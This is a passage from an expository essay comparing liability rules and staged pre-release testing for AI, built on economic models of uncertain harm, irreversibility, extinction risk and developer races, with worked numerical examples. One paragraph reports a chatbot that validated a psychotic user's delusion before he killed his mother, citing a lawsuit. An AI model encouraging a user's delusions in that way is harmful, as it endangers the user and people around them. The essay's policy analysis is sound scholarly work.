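# Liability Rules and Staged Pre-Release Testing for AI under Uncertainty

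## The release decision and two ways to regulate it

Liability rules and pre-release testing are two ways for a government to influence a company that is about to release a new artificial intelligence (AI) system to the public. A liability rule makes the company pay for harm after its system causes it. A testing rule requires the company to try the system on a limited scale and wait for the results before selling it widely. Car makers already face lawsuits over faulty brakes, and drug makers must run trials before they can sell a pill. AI is a difficult case for both kinds of rule because so little is known about a system's harms when it is released.

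A developer with a finished chatbot can release it to everyone now, release it to a few people and watch what happens, or hold it back. Delay denies future users the benefit, but release may hurt people who had no say in the decision. The developer has a fair idea of what customers will pay, but knows much less about how much the chatbot will help fraudsters or mislead voters. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview that some long-term risks are hard even to imagine, and that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) quote the interview in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and build an economic model in which nobody knows the harm and informed people disagree about it. For example, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, considers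 such fears overblown.

### Externalities and internalities

An externality is harm that falls on people other than the developer and the user who chose the system. Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, gives the example of Jack, a lawyer who relies on ChatGPT and passes its errors on to a client. The client has no contract with OpenAI and took no part in its bargain with Jack. Sarel notes that harm to Jack himself would not be an externality. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024) gives student plagiarism as an example of a small externality and the disruption of elections or financial markets as an example of a large one.

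An internality is harm that users do to themselves because they misjudge the system or because it manipulates them. A common example is a social media feed whose algorithm maximises the time people spend on it, to the detriment of their well-being. Users who foresaw this harm would use the feed less or pay less for it, and the developer would lose revenue. The problem arises when users do not foresee the harm, because the developer then does not lose that revenue.

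An AI system can harm both its user (an internality) and someone else (an externality) in a single episode. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a chatbot that validates a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting against him, until he kills her and ruins his own life. A suit filed against OpenAI in December 2025 makes similar allegations.

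### Strict liability and negligence

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist. Under strict liability, the company pays for the injury no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, such as by skipping a braking test that a prudent company would have run. Negligence currently governs most car collisions and is applied to the driver's conduct, though *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) notes that the spread of AI may change which rule applies. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is also the only form of liability that clearly covers AI developers in the United States today.

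Sarel gives an example of how the rules affect precautions. A developer can spend an extra hour reviewing its code, at a cost of $100. A mistake would do $20,000 of harm, and the review lowers the chance of one from 10% to 9%, which reduces expected harm by $200. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $2,000 in damages without the review, or $1,900 with it, including the $100 for the review. Under negligence, it expects to pay $2,000 without the review but only $100 with it, because a careful developer owes no damages, so it does the review under either rule.

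The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to release at all. Suppose, extending Sarel's numbers, that the release would earn the developer $1,000 and do no other good. Even with the review, it would cost society $1,900, so it should not go ahead. Under strict liability, the developer bears the whole $1,900 and does not release. Under negligence, it bears only $100 of it and releases. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008), an economist at Harvard Law School, shows more generally that an injurer who takes reasonable care under negligence ignores the harm that remains and therefore does too much of the risky activity. The excess matters more as the remaining harm grows.

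Courts could close part of this gap by treating a premature release as negligent in itself. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think existing American law could plausibly apply to a developer that released a powerful model without evaluating its potential for misuse. But Shavell observes that courts mostly define negligence by the care someone took, because they would struggle to judge the right level of an activity.

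### Staged testing

In staged testing, a developer releases a system to a limited group before deciding whether to release it widely. A company might give a homework tutor to a few schools for one term, study what the pupils learned and what went wrong, and then decide whether to offer it nationwide. Economists call the first stage beta testing. It differs from red-teaming, in which a developer hires experts to attack the system to find weaknesses. A beta test gives the system to ordinary users, so it can reveal harms that arise in normal use, but it can also cause some of them.

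Either the developer or a regulator may make the second decision. Conditional approval lets a regulator permit or forbid wide release after seeing the results. A regulatory sandbox is the supervised setting for the first stage, with a set limit on use.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a voluntary example. They describe its purpose as learning about risks before wider deployment, but the announcement's title, "Securing Critical Software for the AI Era", suggests that protecting other people's software was at least as important. Still, the project shows that a leading developer will sometimes withhold a finished product from most of its customers.

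The case for testing a system on a small group first depends heavily on whether withdrawing the system after a wide release would stop its harm, a property economists call reversibility. The company can stop the homework tutor's harm by switching it off. But Kellogg Insight points out that OpenAI could not undo ChatGPT's effects by withdrawing it, because so many open-source applications already contain the type of algorithm behind it. A mistake does less harm when the release is reversible, so the case for a small first stage is weaker. If the release is irreversible, that stage may be the only chance to learn about the harm before it is too late to stop it.

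### Two limits on liability

The phrase "limited liability" covers two quite different things in this debate.

A firm cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance, and company law ordinarily protects its shareholders from paying the rest. Lawyers call an injurer who cannot pay in full judgment-proof, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses what happens when potential injurers' assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Imagine a developer with $1 billion, no insurance, and a system that has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, because it can lose at most $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $50 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm. It would also be too ready to release the system.

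The other is a liability shield, a cap on liability or an immunity from it that lawmakers grant deliberately, often in return for meeting a safety standard. Schwartzstein and Shleifer make the economic case for one in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Courts make errors, so firms cannot predict what litigation will cost them, and some stay out of the market or give up on a new product. Society loses whenever the product's benefit to society would have exceeded the firm's profit. A regulator can instead gather information about firms' riskiness in advance, set a standard, and promise lower damages, or none, to firms that comply. Sarel points out that once compliance brings immunity, a developer that could cheaply exceed the standard has no reason to do so.

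Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts too have sometimes protected gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable misuse, partly because the judges thought such liability would be bad for society.

A liability shield weakens liability by design, to encourage activity. A firm's inability to pay weakens liability whether or not anyone wants that, and is a reason to add another control. The two are easy to confuse, even in accounts of the same research. Kellogg Insight quotes Sergio Rebelo recommending "a combination of beta testing and limited liability", which sounds like a proposal for a shield. The abstract of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, makes clear that it is not. Under that proposal, developers are liable for external harm, and combining liability with mandatory tests works even though they may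 be unable to pay for all the harm.

### Shavell's four factors

Lawyers and economists still compare the two approaches largely by the four factors that Shavell identified in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984): who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. Sarel applied all four to ChatGPT in 2023.

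Shavell argues that a regulator who understands an activity less well than the firms engaged in it will set standards that are too strict or too lax, so it is better to let the firms decide and make them pay for their mistakes. Sarel thinks this applies to AI, because developers know their own code and the available precautions, and because the technology moves faster than the agencies. The argument is persuasive for precautions but much less so for the harm itself. Knowing how to train a model gives a company no special insight into how the model will affect an election, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic about such effects than the rest of society.

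Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If so, liability erodes the knowledge advantage that made it attractive. The knowledge factor favours liability for choosing precautions, but gives it little support for deciding whether to release a system whose social effects are unknown.

A developer's ability to pay depends on the size of the harm. A large developer can easily compensate Jack's client. An individual programmer may not be able to, and even a rich company has its limit. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in favour of strict liability, concedes that a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Developers also cannot count on insurance to raise that limit. Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI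 from corporate policies, and Shavell noted in 1984 that an injurer who knows its liability is limited has no incentive to buy cover. This factor therefore supports liability for ordinary accidents, at least against well-funded firms, and regulation for catastrophes, because regulation can act on a firm of any size before the harm occurs.

The chance that whoever caused the harm will escape suit is a clearer reason to regulate. Shavell listed three reasons why victims fail to sue: the harm is spread too thinly for any one victim to find a case worthwhile, it appears so late that the evidence has gone stale, or nobody can tell who caused it. All three can arise with AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login; the victim may never learn that AI played a part. Sarel adds that a system which keeps learning may have corrected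 its error by the time a case begins, so the plaintiff must reconstruct an earlier version.

Concentrated harms are different, and American courts have begun to hear the first suits over chatbots and suicide. Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of them. Shavell's 2008 survey also describes a standard remedy for harms that go unsued. If only one harm in four leads to a payment, courts can award four times the damage, so that the injurer's expected payment again equals the expected harm. For large harms, though, this remedy runs into the earlier problem of limited assets, because a firm can't pay quadrupled damages in full once the harm exceeds a quarter of what it owns.

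Administrative cost is the factor that most favours liability. Regulation costs money for every firm it covers, whereas courts become involved only when something goes wrong. Even so, Shavell cites estimates that the liability system consumes a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Sarel thinks AI regulation would be especially costly, because developers can move their servers abroad and each country has a reason to leave regulation to others. But only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, which would limit the cost for an agency that monitored only them. The cost also depends on what must be tested. Rebelo compares requiring tests for trivial updates to requiring a new clinical trial for an aspirin whose colour has changed.

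Sarel concludes that three of the factors tend to favour liability, though ability to pay does so only where developers have the resources. The risk of escape from suit tends to favour regulation unless the law can overcome it. Van der Merwe and colleagues weigh much the same considerations but would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. They and Sarel disagree mostly about which harms to consider. Sarel reasons mainly from the example of Jack and his client, while Van der Merwe and colleagues are thinking of escaped computer worms and mass casualties. For large or widespread harms, the second and third factors seem to outweigh any administrative savings.

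Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers sometimes escape paying. Sarel is more doubtful, and warns that a regulator that expects lawsuits to deter firms may neglect its own work.

### Four positions on AI release

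Shavell's first factor is who already holds the relevant knowledge. Before an AI system is released, much of that knowledge does not exist, and someone has to produce it by using the system on real people. The main proposals differ over who should do this, at what scale, and who pays for any resulting harm.

The simplest approach is to make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them decide when to release. The Noema essay proposes this, treating frontier AI like dynamite or wild animals. A second group would add required tests to liability, because a developer that cannot pay for the worst outcomes will take too little account of them. Rebelo and colleagues held this position in 2023. By 2026 the same three economists had moved to staged testing subject to a regulator's approval, with the regulator deciding after the first stage whether to allow wide release. Others would release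 early with limited liability, on the view that wide use is the quickest way to learn and that a reversible system can still be withdrawn if the results are bad.

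## How the models represent uncertain harm and benefit

The choice between liability and testing depends partly on how much harm a release might do, who would bear it, and how much a trial would reveal. Economists model these factors to compare a developer's choices with those of a planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's benefits and harms.

### The two-period model

In the model that Guerreiro and colleagues published in May 2026, one developer has a finished system that N households might use. In each of two periods, the short run and the long run, a household can buy a licence to use the system, and that use is worth u to the household in money. Because the developer is the only seller and all households value the system equally, it charges u and collects the whole benefit as revenue. The price makes no difference to society as a whole because it only moves money from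 households to the developer.

Each additional user also harms every household, including those that never bought a licence, by an amount φ². If μ households use the system, each household loses φ²μ, and all N households together lose Nφ²μ. The developer lives in the same society and may suffer too. Its share of the harm, χ (chi), is 1 if it suffers as much as one household and 0 if it suffers nothing. In their March 2025 version, Guerreiro and colleagues did not use χ and assumed that the developer always suffered as much as one household.

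Nobody knows φ² when the system is finished, so people assign probabilities to it, and the immediate gain or loss from a release depends on the expected harm, E[φ²]. Guerreiro and colleagues square φ because it measures how far the system strays from what society wants, and straying in either direction does harm. They also assume that φ is zero on average, which makes its variance equal to the expected harm. So when they recommend testing a system because "uncertainty is high", they are also saying that its expected harm is high. The model cannot represent a system that is very uncertain but harmless on average, or one with good side effects, such as a homework tutor whose pupils go on to help their classmates.

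Some effects take years to appear, so harm in the first period also contains a random element that averages zero. Low harm in that period is therefore evidence, but not proof, that later harm will be low. After the first period, the developer can withdraw the system, which ends the harm completely. Everyone gives the first period a weight of 1 − β and the second a weight of β. The two periods count equally when β = ½, and a higher β puts more weight on the long run.

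### Two thresholds for release

Without any regulation, the developer gains u from each user and expects to lose χE[φ²]. It releases the system to everyone if

χ × E[φ²] ≤ u.

The planner counts the same benefit but adds up the harm to all N households and the developer. Leaving aside what a release might teach, it releases only if

(N + χ) × E[φ²] ≤ u.

The developer therefore tolerates expected harm of up to u/χ per user, or any amount if χ = 0, while the planner tolerates only up to u/(N + χ). If expected harm falls between these limits, the developer releases a system that society would be better off without. Doubling the population roughly halves the planner's limit and leaves the developer's unchanged. In a large country, a harm too small for any one person to notice can still outweigh the benefit.

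Both conditions apply again in period two, with whatever people have learned about the harm by then.

The models represent harm to users (internalities) through the price users will pay. If the system is worth 10 to a user but also does them 4 of harm, a user who foresees the harm will pay at most 6, so 6 replaces u in both conditions. If the user does not foresee it, the developer can still charge 10 while the planner counts a net benefit of 6, which widens the gap between their decisions.

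The assumption that the developer collects all of u overstates what it earns, because many people use chatbots for free or pay much less than the service is worth to them. A developer that collected only half the benefit would stop at half the expected harm, though in a large population that limit would still be far above the planner's.

### A worked example

Let u = 10, N = 9 and χ = 1, so that each user harms ten parties equally, nine households and the developer. The population is small to keep the arithmetic simple. The harm per user to each party is 0 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, so the expected harm is 2. Guerreiro and colleagues allow developers to be more optimistic than everyone else, but here all parties agree on the probabilities, so any conflict comes from who bears the harm.

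One more user brings the developer a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 2. This is a net gain of 8, so the developer releases the system at once. Society also gains 10, but ten parties each face an expected harm of 2, which leaves a net loss of 10. The expected harm per party is below the developer's limit of 10 but above the planner's limit of 1.

Now suppose that a trial in period one reveals the harm exactly. (Guerreiro and colleagues assume that some doubt always remains.) The gains and losses per user are then:

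| Decision | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once, harm unknown | +8 | −10 |
| Release after good news (harm is 0) | +10 | +10 |
| Release after bad news (harm is 5) | +5 | −40 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The planner releases after good news and withholds after bad news. Before the trial, the expected value of that policy is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 per user in period two. Left to itself, the developer would release even after bad news, because it would still gain 5 per user while society lost 40.

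### What a test is worth

The value of information is the average result when society decides after learning it, minus the result of the best decision without it. Without information, society's best decision is to withhold the system, which yields 0. Full information is therefore worth 6 per user, or 54 across nine households.

The same information is worth nothing to the developer. If it decided after learning the result, it would expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 per user, the same as from releasing without the information, because neither result would change its decision. This developer has no commercial reason to run a trial, even a free one. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude this extreme case by assuming that the result might be bad enough to make the developer withdraw, which in the example would take a harm above 10. Even so, their unregulated developer runs a limited trial only when its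 own expected share of the harm exceeds what it can charge.

Testers harm other people just as later users do, so a trial has a cost. In the example, each tester costs society an expected 10 in period one. If the two periods have equal weight and a trial on a single household would reveal the truth, the trial costs 5 and has an expected benefit of 27, half of the 54, for a net gain of 22. Releasing the product to all nine households for one period and withdrawing it if the results are bad would produce the same information at a cost of 45, for a net loss of 18. A trial is not worthwhile if it needs more than 60% of the population to reveal the truth.

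That 60% is what Guerreiro and colleagues call the planner's information benefit-cost ratio. It is the expected gain per user from a well-informed decision later, divided by the expected loss from one more tester now, with each period weighted. With three quarters of the weight on the long run, the ratio in the example rises to 1.8. Even a full release in period one would then be better than never releasing, though a small trial that revealed as much information would be better still.

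Two assumptions make testing more attractive in the model. The first few testers greatly increase the chance of learning something, with each later one adding less, and a trial has no fixed cost. The planner therefore always wants at least a tiny trial of any system too risky to release. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fixed costs would leave some systems neither tested nor released. This exception could matter a good deal for minor products, because real trials need staff, monitoring and enough users to detect an effect.

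### When nobody can undo a release

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied an irreversible decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their argument with a tract of land that an owner can develop now or preserve for now. Development is permanent, while an owner who preserves the land learns more about its value and can then choose again. The right comparison is therefore between developing now and preserving the land with the freedom to decide later.

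Analysts often replace the uncertain future with its average and make the decisions for both periods today. Fisher shows that this simplification never overstates the value of waiting and often understates it. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that choosing the better option after learning the facts is, on average, at least as good as choosing the option with the better average beforehand. Arrow and Fisher called the difference in expected value between these two approaches quasi-option value.

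This can reverse a decision, as a variation on the worked example shows. If the probability of harm is 0.15 instead of 0.4, expected harm is 0.75, below the planner's limit of 1, and a release is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 per user to society in each period. Suppose that the release is irreversible, that the truth about the harm will emerge after one period even if nobody uses the system, and that payoffs from the two periods are added without discounting. Releasing now brings 2.5 in each period, or 5 in total. Waiting brings nothing in the first period and 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 in the second. Society should therefore wait, even though the release passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The quasi-option value is 8.5 − 2.5 = 6 per user. If the developer could withdraw the system, immediate release would be best, because society would collect 2.5 in the first period and 8.5 in the second.

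Irreversibility does not always justify delay. For example, at a probability of 0.1, releasing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, make the same point by quoting the original article, in which irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting and the decision-maker then weighs them against the costs as usual. They add that quasi-option value corrects the error of ignoring future learning. An analyst who has allowed for that learning from the start has already included quasi-option value and does not need to add it as a separate benefit.

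The OECD lists three conditions that must all hold: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. AI fits the third least well, because people may learn about some harms only by using the system. Fisher and Hanemann accept that in such cases the argument favours some early use.

Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by setting β to zero, so that only the first period counts. A society that cannot reverse a release can still postpone it or keep it small, but a model without a second period cannot represent either choice. Their rule then allows any release that meets the planner's condition and forbids all others. At a probability of 0.15, it would allow the release at once, although waiting is worth more. At the original probability of 0.4, it would forbid even a trial on one household, although with equal weights on the two periods such a trial would be worth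 14 to society, even if the tester could never give the system up.

### Equal averages and unequal dangers

The release thresholds depend only on the expected harm, which can be the same for very different systems. Each system in the following table has an expected harm of 2 per user to each party, and the other numbers are the same as in the worked example.

| Harm per user to each party | Society's result from immediate release, per user | Society's result in period two after a fully revealing test, per user |
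|---|---|---|
| 2 for certain | −10 | 0 |
| 5 with probability 0.4 | −10 | 6 |
| 10,000 with probability 1 in 5,000 | −10 | 9.998 |

If the harm is certain, a test is worthless because there is nothing to learn. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, a single tester causes society a loss of about 100,000 when the system turns out to be dangerous. A trial may also fail to reveal a danger that appears only in unusual circumstances. These problems weaken what otherwise seems the best case for testing, where the system is almost certainly safe and a test would establish that. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for very large harms in their probabilities, but they represent learning from a trial with a single number, the chance that it produces information. That chance depends on how many people take part, not on the kind of harm.

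They also make harm proportional to the number of users, so a trial on one household in nine does one ninth of the damage. That seems reasonable for spam or student plagiarism, but not for a system that could help one person make a biological weapon. Suppose that in the bad case the first user alone causes the full harm of 450 that nine users would cause in the worked example. A one-household trial would then leave society 58 worse off on balance, instead of 22 better off. A developer could lower that risk by choosing trustworthy testers, but they would reveal less about what criminals would do.

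Other harms, by contrast, appear only when a system is widely used. A trading program may be harmless when three funds use it but cause a crash when three hundred do. A small trial would be cheap but would probably find nothing wrong.

These calculations also require a probability of harm, and for a new kind of system any single figure may be little more than a guess. One alternative is to specify a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst result within that range. In the worked example, suppose the probability of harm is between 0.1 and 0.6. Immediate release is worth +5 per user to society at 0.1 and −20 at 0.6, so a planner using this rule would withhold the system. The planner would still approve a fully revealing trial on one household, which is worth 8 to society even at a probability of 0.6.

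A weakness of the worst-case rule is that its result depends entirely on where the range ends. If the planner cannot rule out that harm is certain, the worst-case value of the trial falls to −20, so the planner rejects the trial and learns nothing. Economists can also apply the rule to something other than the harm itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) uses an ordinary probability for whether a technology is dangerous and applies worst-case reasoning to what the firm might learn or want.

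For catastrophes, average harm can stop being a useful measure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by Martin Weitzman and others to support aggressive precaution under deep uncertainty, because standard expected-utility calculations fail in those conditions. Suppose that each tenfold increase in harm is only five times less likely than the one before. Each increase then adds twice as much to the average as the previous one, so the average depends almost entirely on the largest harm the analyst includes. The thresholds of Guerreiro and colleagues require a finite expected harm, so they cannot be used in that situation.

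The precautionary principle is a legal response to the same worry. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote its best-known version, from the Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Like the worst-case rule, the principle doesn't specify how much benefit society should give up for a given gain in safety.

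### Extinction weighed against growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published the following year in *American Economic Review: Insights*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) studies that trade-off for the most extreme harm, human extinction. Jones supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, and that each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. A planner decides how many years of use to allow. Jones says that the risk figures are invented for illustration.

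The planner continues as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is at least the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States, where people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. Growth of 10% divided by a risk of 1% gives 10, so the planner starts. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life rises. The planner stops when it reaches 10.

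How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma). At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. The planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction.

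The results are just as sensitive to the risk. At 2% a year, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never starts, whichever value of γ applies. At 1.5%, the same formula with γ = 1 gives a little under seven years. Jones thinks the uncertainty surely covers both 1% and 2%, so better knowledge of the risk would be extremely valuable. But the planner in this model treats the risk as known and cannot investigate it.

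In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk at the moment of adoption and calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. He also considers what happens if AI halves the ordinary death rate, or if it immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
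| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extinction risk. Longer lives justify far more, because lower death rates and a lower chance of extinction both reduce the chance of dying, and neither is subject to the limit on what consumption can add. Giving more weight to the future strengthens both results. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them.

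In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering only people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Both results depend on treating extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Jones points out that in his model, a certainty that 10% of people die is exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone does. Many people consider the second much worse, and he grants that their view could justify lower limits.

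Jones also notes that spending on safety might reduce the risk, and that it may be best to delay the technology until the risk has fallen. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) estimates how much to spend. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's national output would remove half of that removable part. Under those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, or 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%. These amounts are large even though nobody has measured the risk, and they depend heavily on the guess about how well the spending works.

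Jones asks how much risk the benefits of AI justify. The planner in Jones's model already counts everyone, so a firm's interests cannot diverge from society's. Guerreiro and colleagues study that divergence, but they measure harm in money and let it add up without limit, so their model cannot show how people's tolerance for a risk of death changes as they grow richer. Their approach is better suited to fraud or polarisation than to extinction.

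### Rival developers

Neither model includes competitors. In the worked example, a developer that withholds its system prevents all of the harm. If a rival is about to sell an equally dangerous system to the same customers, withholding may prevent very little harm and cost the developer its entire revenue. The same would be true of a rule that binds only one of the two firms.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The model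 covers building a system, not deciding whether to release it, but a similar pressure could affect releases. If it does, the threshold for a lone developer understates how much harm a firm would tolerate when it expects a rival to release first.

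## The case for making developers pay for harm

Even a developer without rivals releases AI systems too readily, because most of the harm falls on other people. Competition can make this worse. Liability corrects the problem by making the developer pay for all the harm its system does, so that it has to weigh that harm against its revenue. Nobody then needs to tell the developer which systems to release or how to make them safe.

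### Prices instead of instructions

A regulator who writes safety rules has to know which precautions work. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil says that nobody yet knows this about advanced AI, including the leading labs. But liability leaves the labs, which have most of the expertise, to find out what works. Shavell and Sarel saw the same advantage in it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, relies on this advantage in a model product-liability bill, noting that developers hold the training data, evaluation results and control mechanisms.

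Liability also rewards precautions that no rule requires, because a firm that pays for harm profits from any measure that costs less than the harm it prevents. A firm that only has to pass prescribed tests earns nothing by inventing another. Sometimes the best precaution is to delay release. Weil wants a lab that sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction to hold its system back for six months if better tools for understanding it are on the way. It would be hard to write a rule that told every lab when to do that. Liability also lets the maker of a harmless product, such as a homework tutor, release it as soon as it is finished, without seeking approval.

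In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He does not oppose safety rules, but he asks that any statute creating them include a savings clause stating that the rules do not displace lawsuits.

The argument depends on strict liability. Under negligence, a victim must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil points out that not releasing the system does not count as such a step under current American law. But courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which can cause serious physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks judges or legislatures could extend that doctrine to AI systems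 whose makers cannot predict or control them.

Some kinds of strict liability would discourage safety work. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, examines a rule that makes manufacturers strictly liable when a product malfunctions, meaning it doesn't perform as its maker evidently intended. Programmers usually write safety goals as prohibitions, such as "do not crash". Every crash then counts as a malfunction, however good the design, so adding the safeguard exposes the manufacturer to liability. Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax and would instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning. That test seems better suited to users than to bystanders, who never see the warning. A rule that makes manufacturers pay for harm, whether or not the product malfunctioned, avoids the problem more simply. The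 manufacturer is liable for a crash even without the safeguard, so adding it only reduces how often the manufacturer has to pay.

### Full liability in the two-period model

Suppose the developer in the two-period model must compensate every household for the harm it suffers. Each user then costs the developer an expected N × E[φ²] in payments, on top of its own share of the harm, χ × E[φ²]. Its expected gain per user becomes

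u − χ × E[φ²] − N × E[φ²] = u − (N + χ) × E[φ²].

The right-hand side is the planner's net benefit per user. The payments do not change society's total gain, because households receive whatever the developer pays. The same equality holds in both periods and after any test result, so a developer that maximises its own gain also maximises society's. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the developer's decisions about testing, release and innovation are socially optimal, provided it shares society's beliefs about the harm and nothing limits what it can pay.

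In the worked example, each user does an expected 2 of harm to each of nine households, so the expected payment is 18:

| Decision | Developer without liability | Expected payment | Developer with full liability | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once, harm unknown | +8 | 18 | −10 | −10 |
| Release after good news | +10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Release after bad news | +5 | 45 | −40 | −40 |

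With full liability, the developer would withdraw the system after bad news, so a fully revealing test is worth 54 to the developer instead of nothing. The test is worth the same amount to society. If the two periods have equal weight, the developer would run the one-household trial voluntarily, and a law requiring the trial would add nothing.

Actual liability could be above or below this target. Weil says American courts tend to value a death at somewhat less than the $10 million or so that regulators use, largely because courts do not count what the victim's life was worth to the victim. If awards covered only 40% of the true loss, the expected payment in the example would be 7.2, and the developer would gain 0.8 per user by releasing at once.

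Full liability can also deter useful releases if the developer collects only part of the benefit, as the maker of a free chatbot does. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.15, so that an immediate release is worth 2.5 per user to society. A developer that earns only 5 of the 10 in benefit would expect to lose 2.5 per user, so it would withhold the system.

Shared beliefs about the probability of harm matter just as much. If society put that probability at 0.4 and a developer put it at 0.1, the developer would expect to gain 5 per user even after paying for all the harm, while society would expect to lose 10.

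### Charging for expected harm in advance

A government could also tax developers before release, by an amount equal to the expected harm. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2025) studies such a tax in a model with two competing technologies. Firms in different industries choose which one to use, and scientists choose which one to improve. Either technology may turn out to be harmful, and people can find out only by using it.

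Suppose each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value, and a harmful technology does 15 of harm. After one round it is worth only 10, so it is not worth using. After two rounds it is worth 20, so using it brings a net gain of 5. A charge of 15 for the harm would prevent use of the first version but allow the second, while a ban would rule out that gain. This is why Gans finds that society may sometimes want more research on a technology it knows to be harmful.

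In Gans's model, a tax on suppliers equal to expected harm leads both firms and scientists to make the socially best choices. Gans assumes a particular relationship between research effort and success, which removes the separate distortion of scientists crowding into the leading technology because they ignore how little each newcomer adds. The result also depends on everyone starting with the same probability of harm, so no one disputes how large the tax should be. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes generally fall short in their model because developers disagree with the regulator and can keep their beliefs private.

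In practice, a government may struggle to tax a product that nobody has shown to be harmful. When Gans allows taxes only on proven harm, liability does at least as well as the tax. Suppose one technology is known to be harmful, and its new rival has a 40% chance of being harmful and an expected harm of 6. The rival is not taxed, but under liability its suppliers and users expect to pay if the harm appears. Even if they can pay no more than the rival's value of 10, their expected payment is 4, which is closer to the expected harm than a tax of zero.

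Bans on use do no better than the tax, and bans on research do worse. But the case for prohibition is stronger when a technology's harm would exceed 20, the value of even its improved version in this example.

### Damages for near misses

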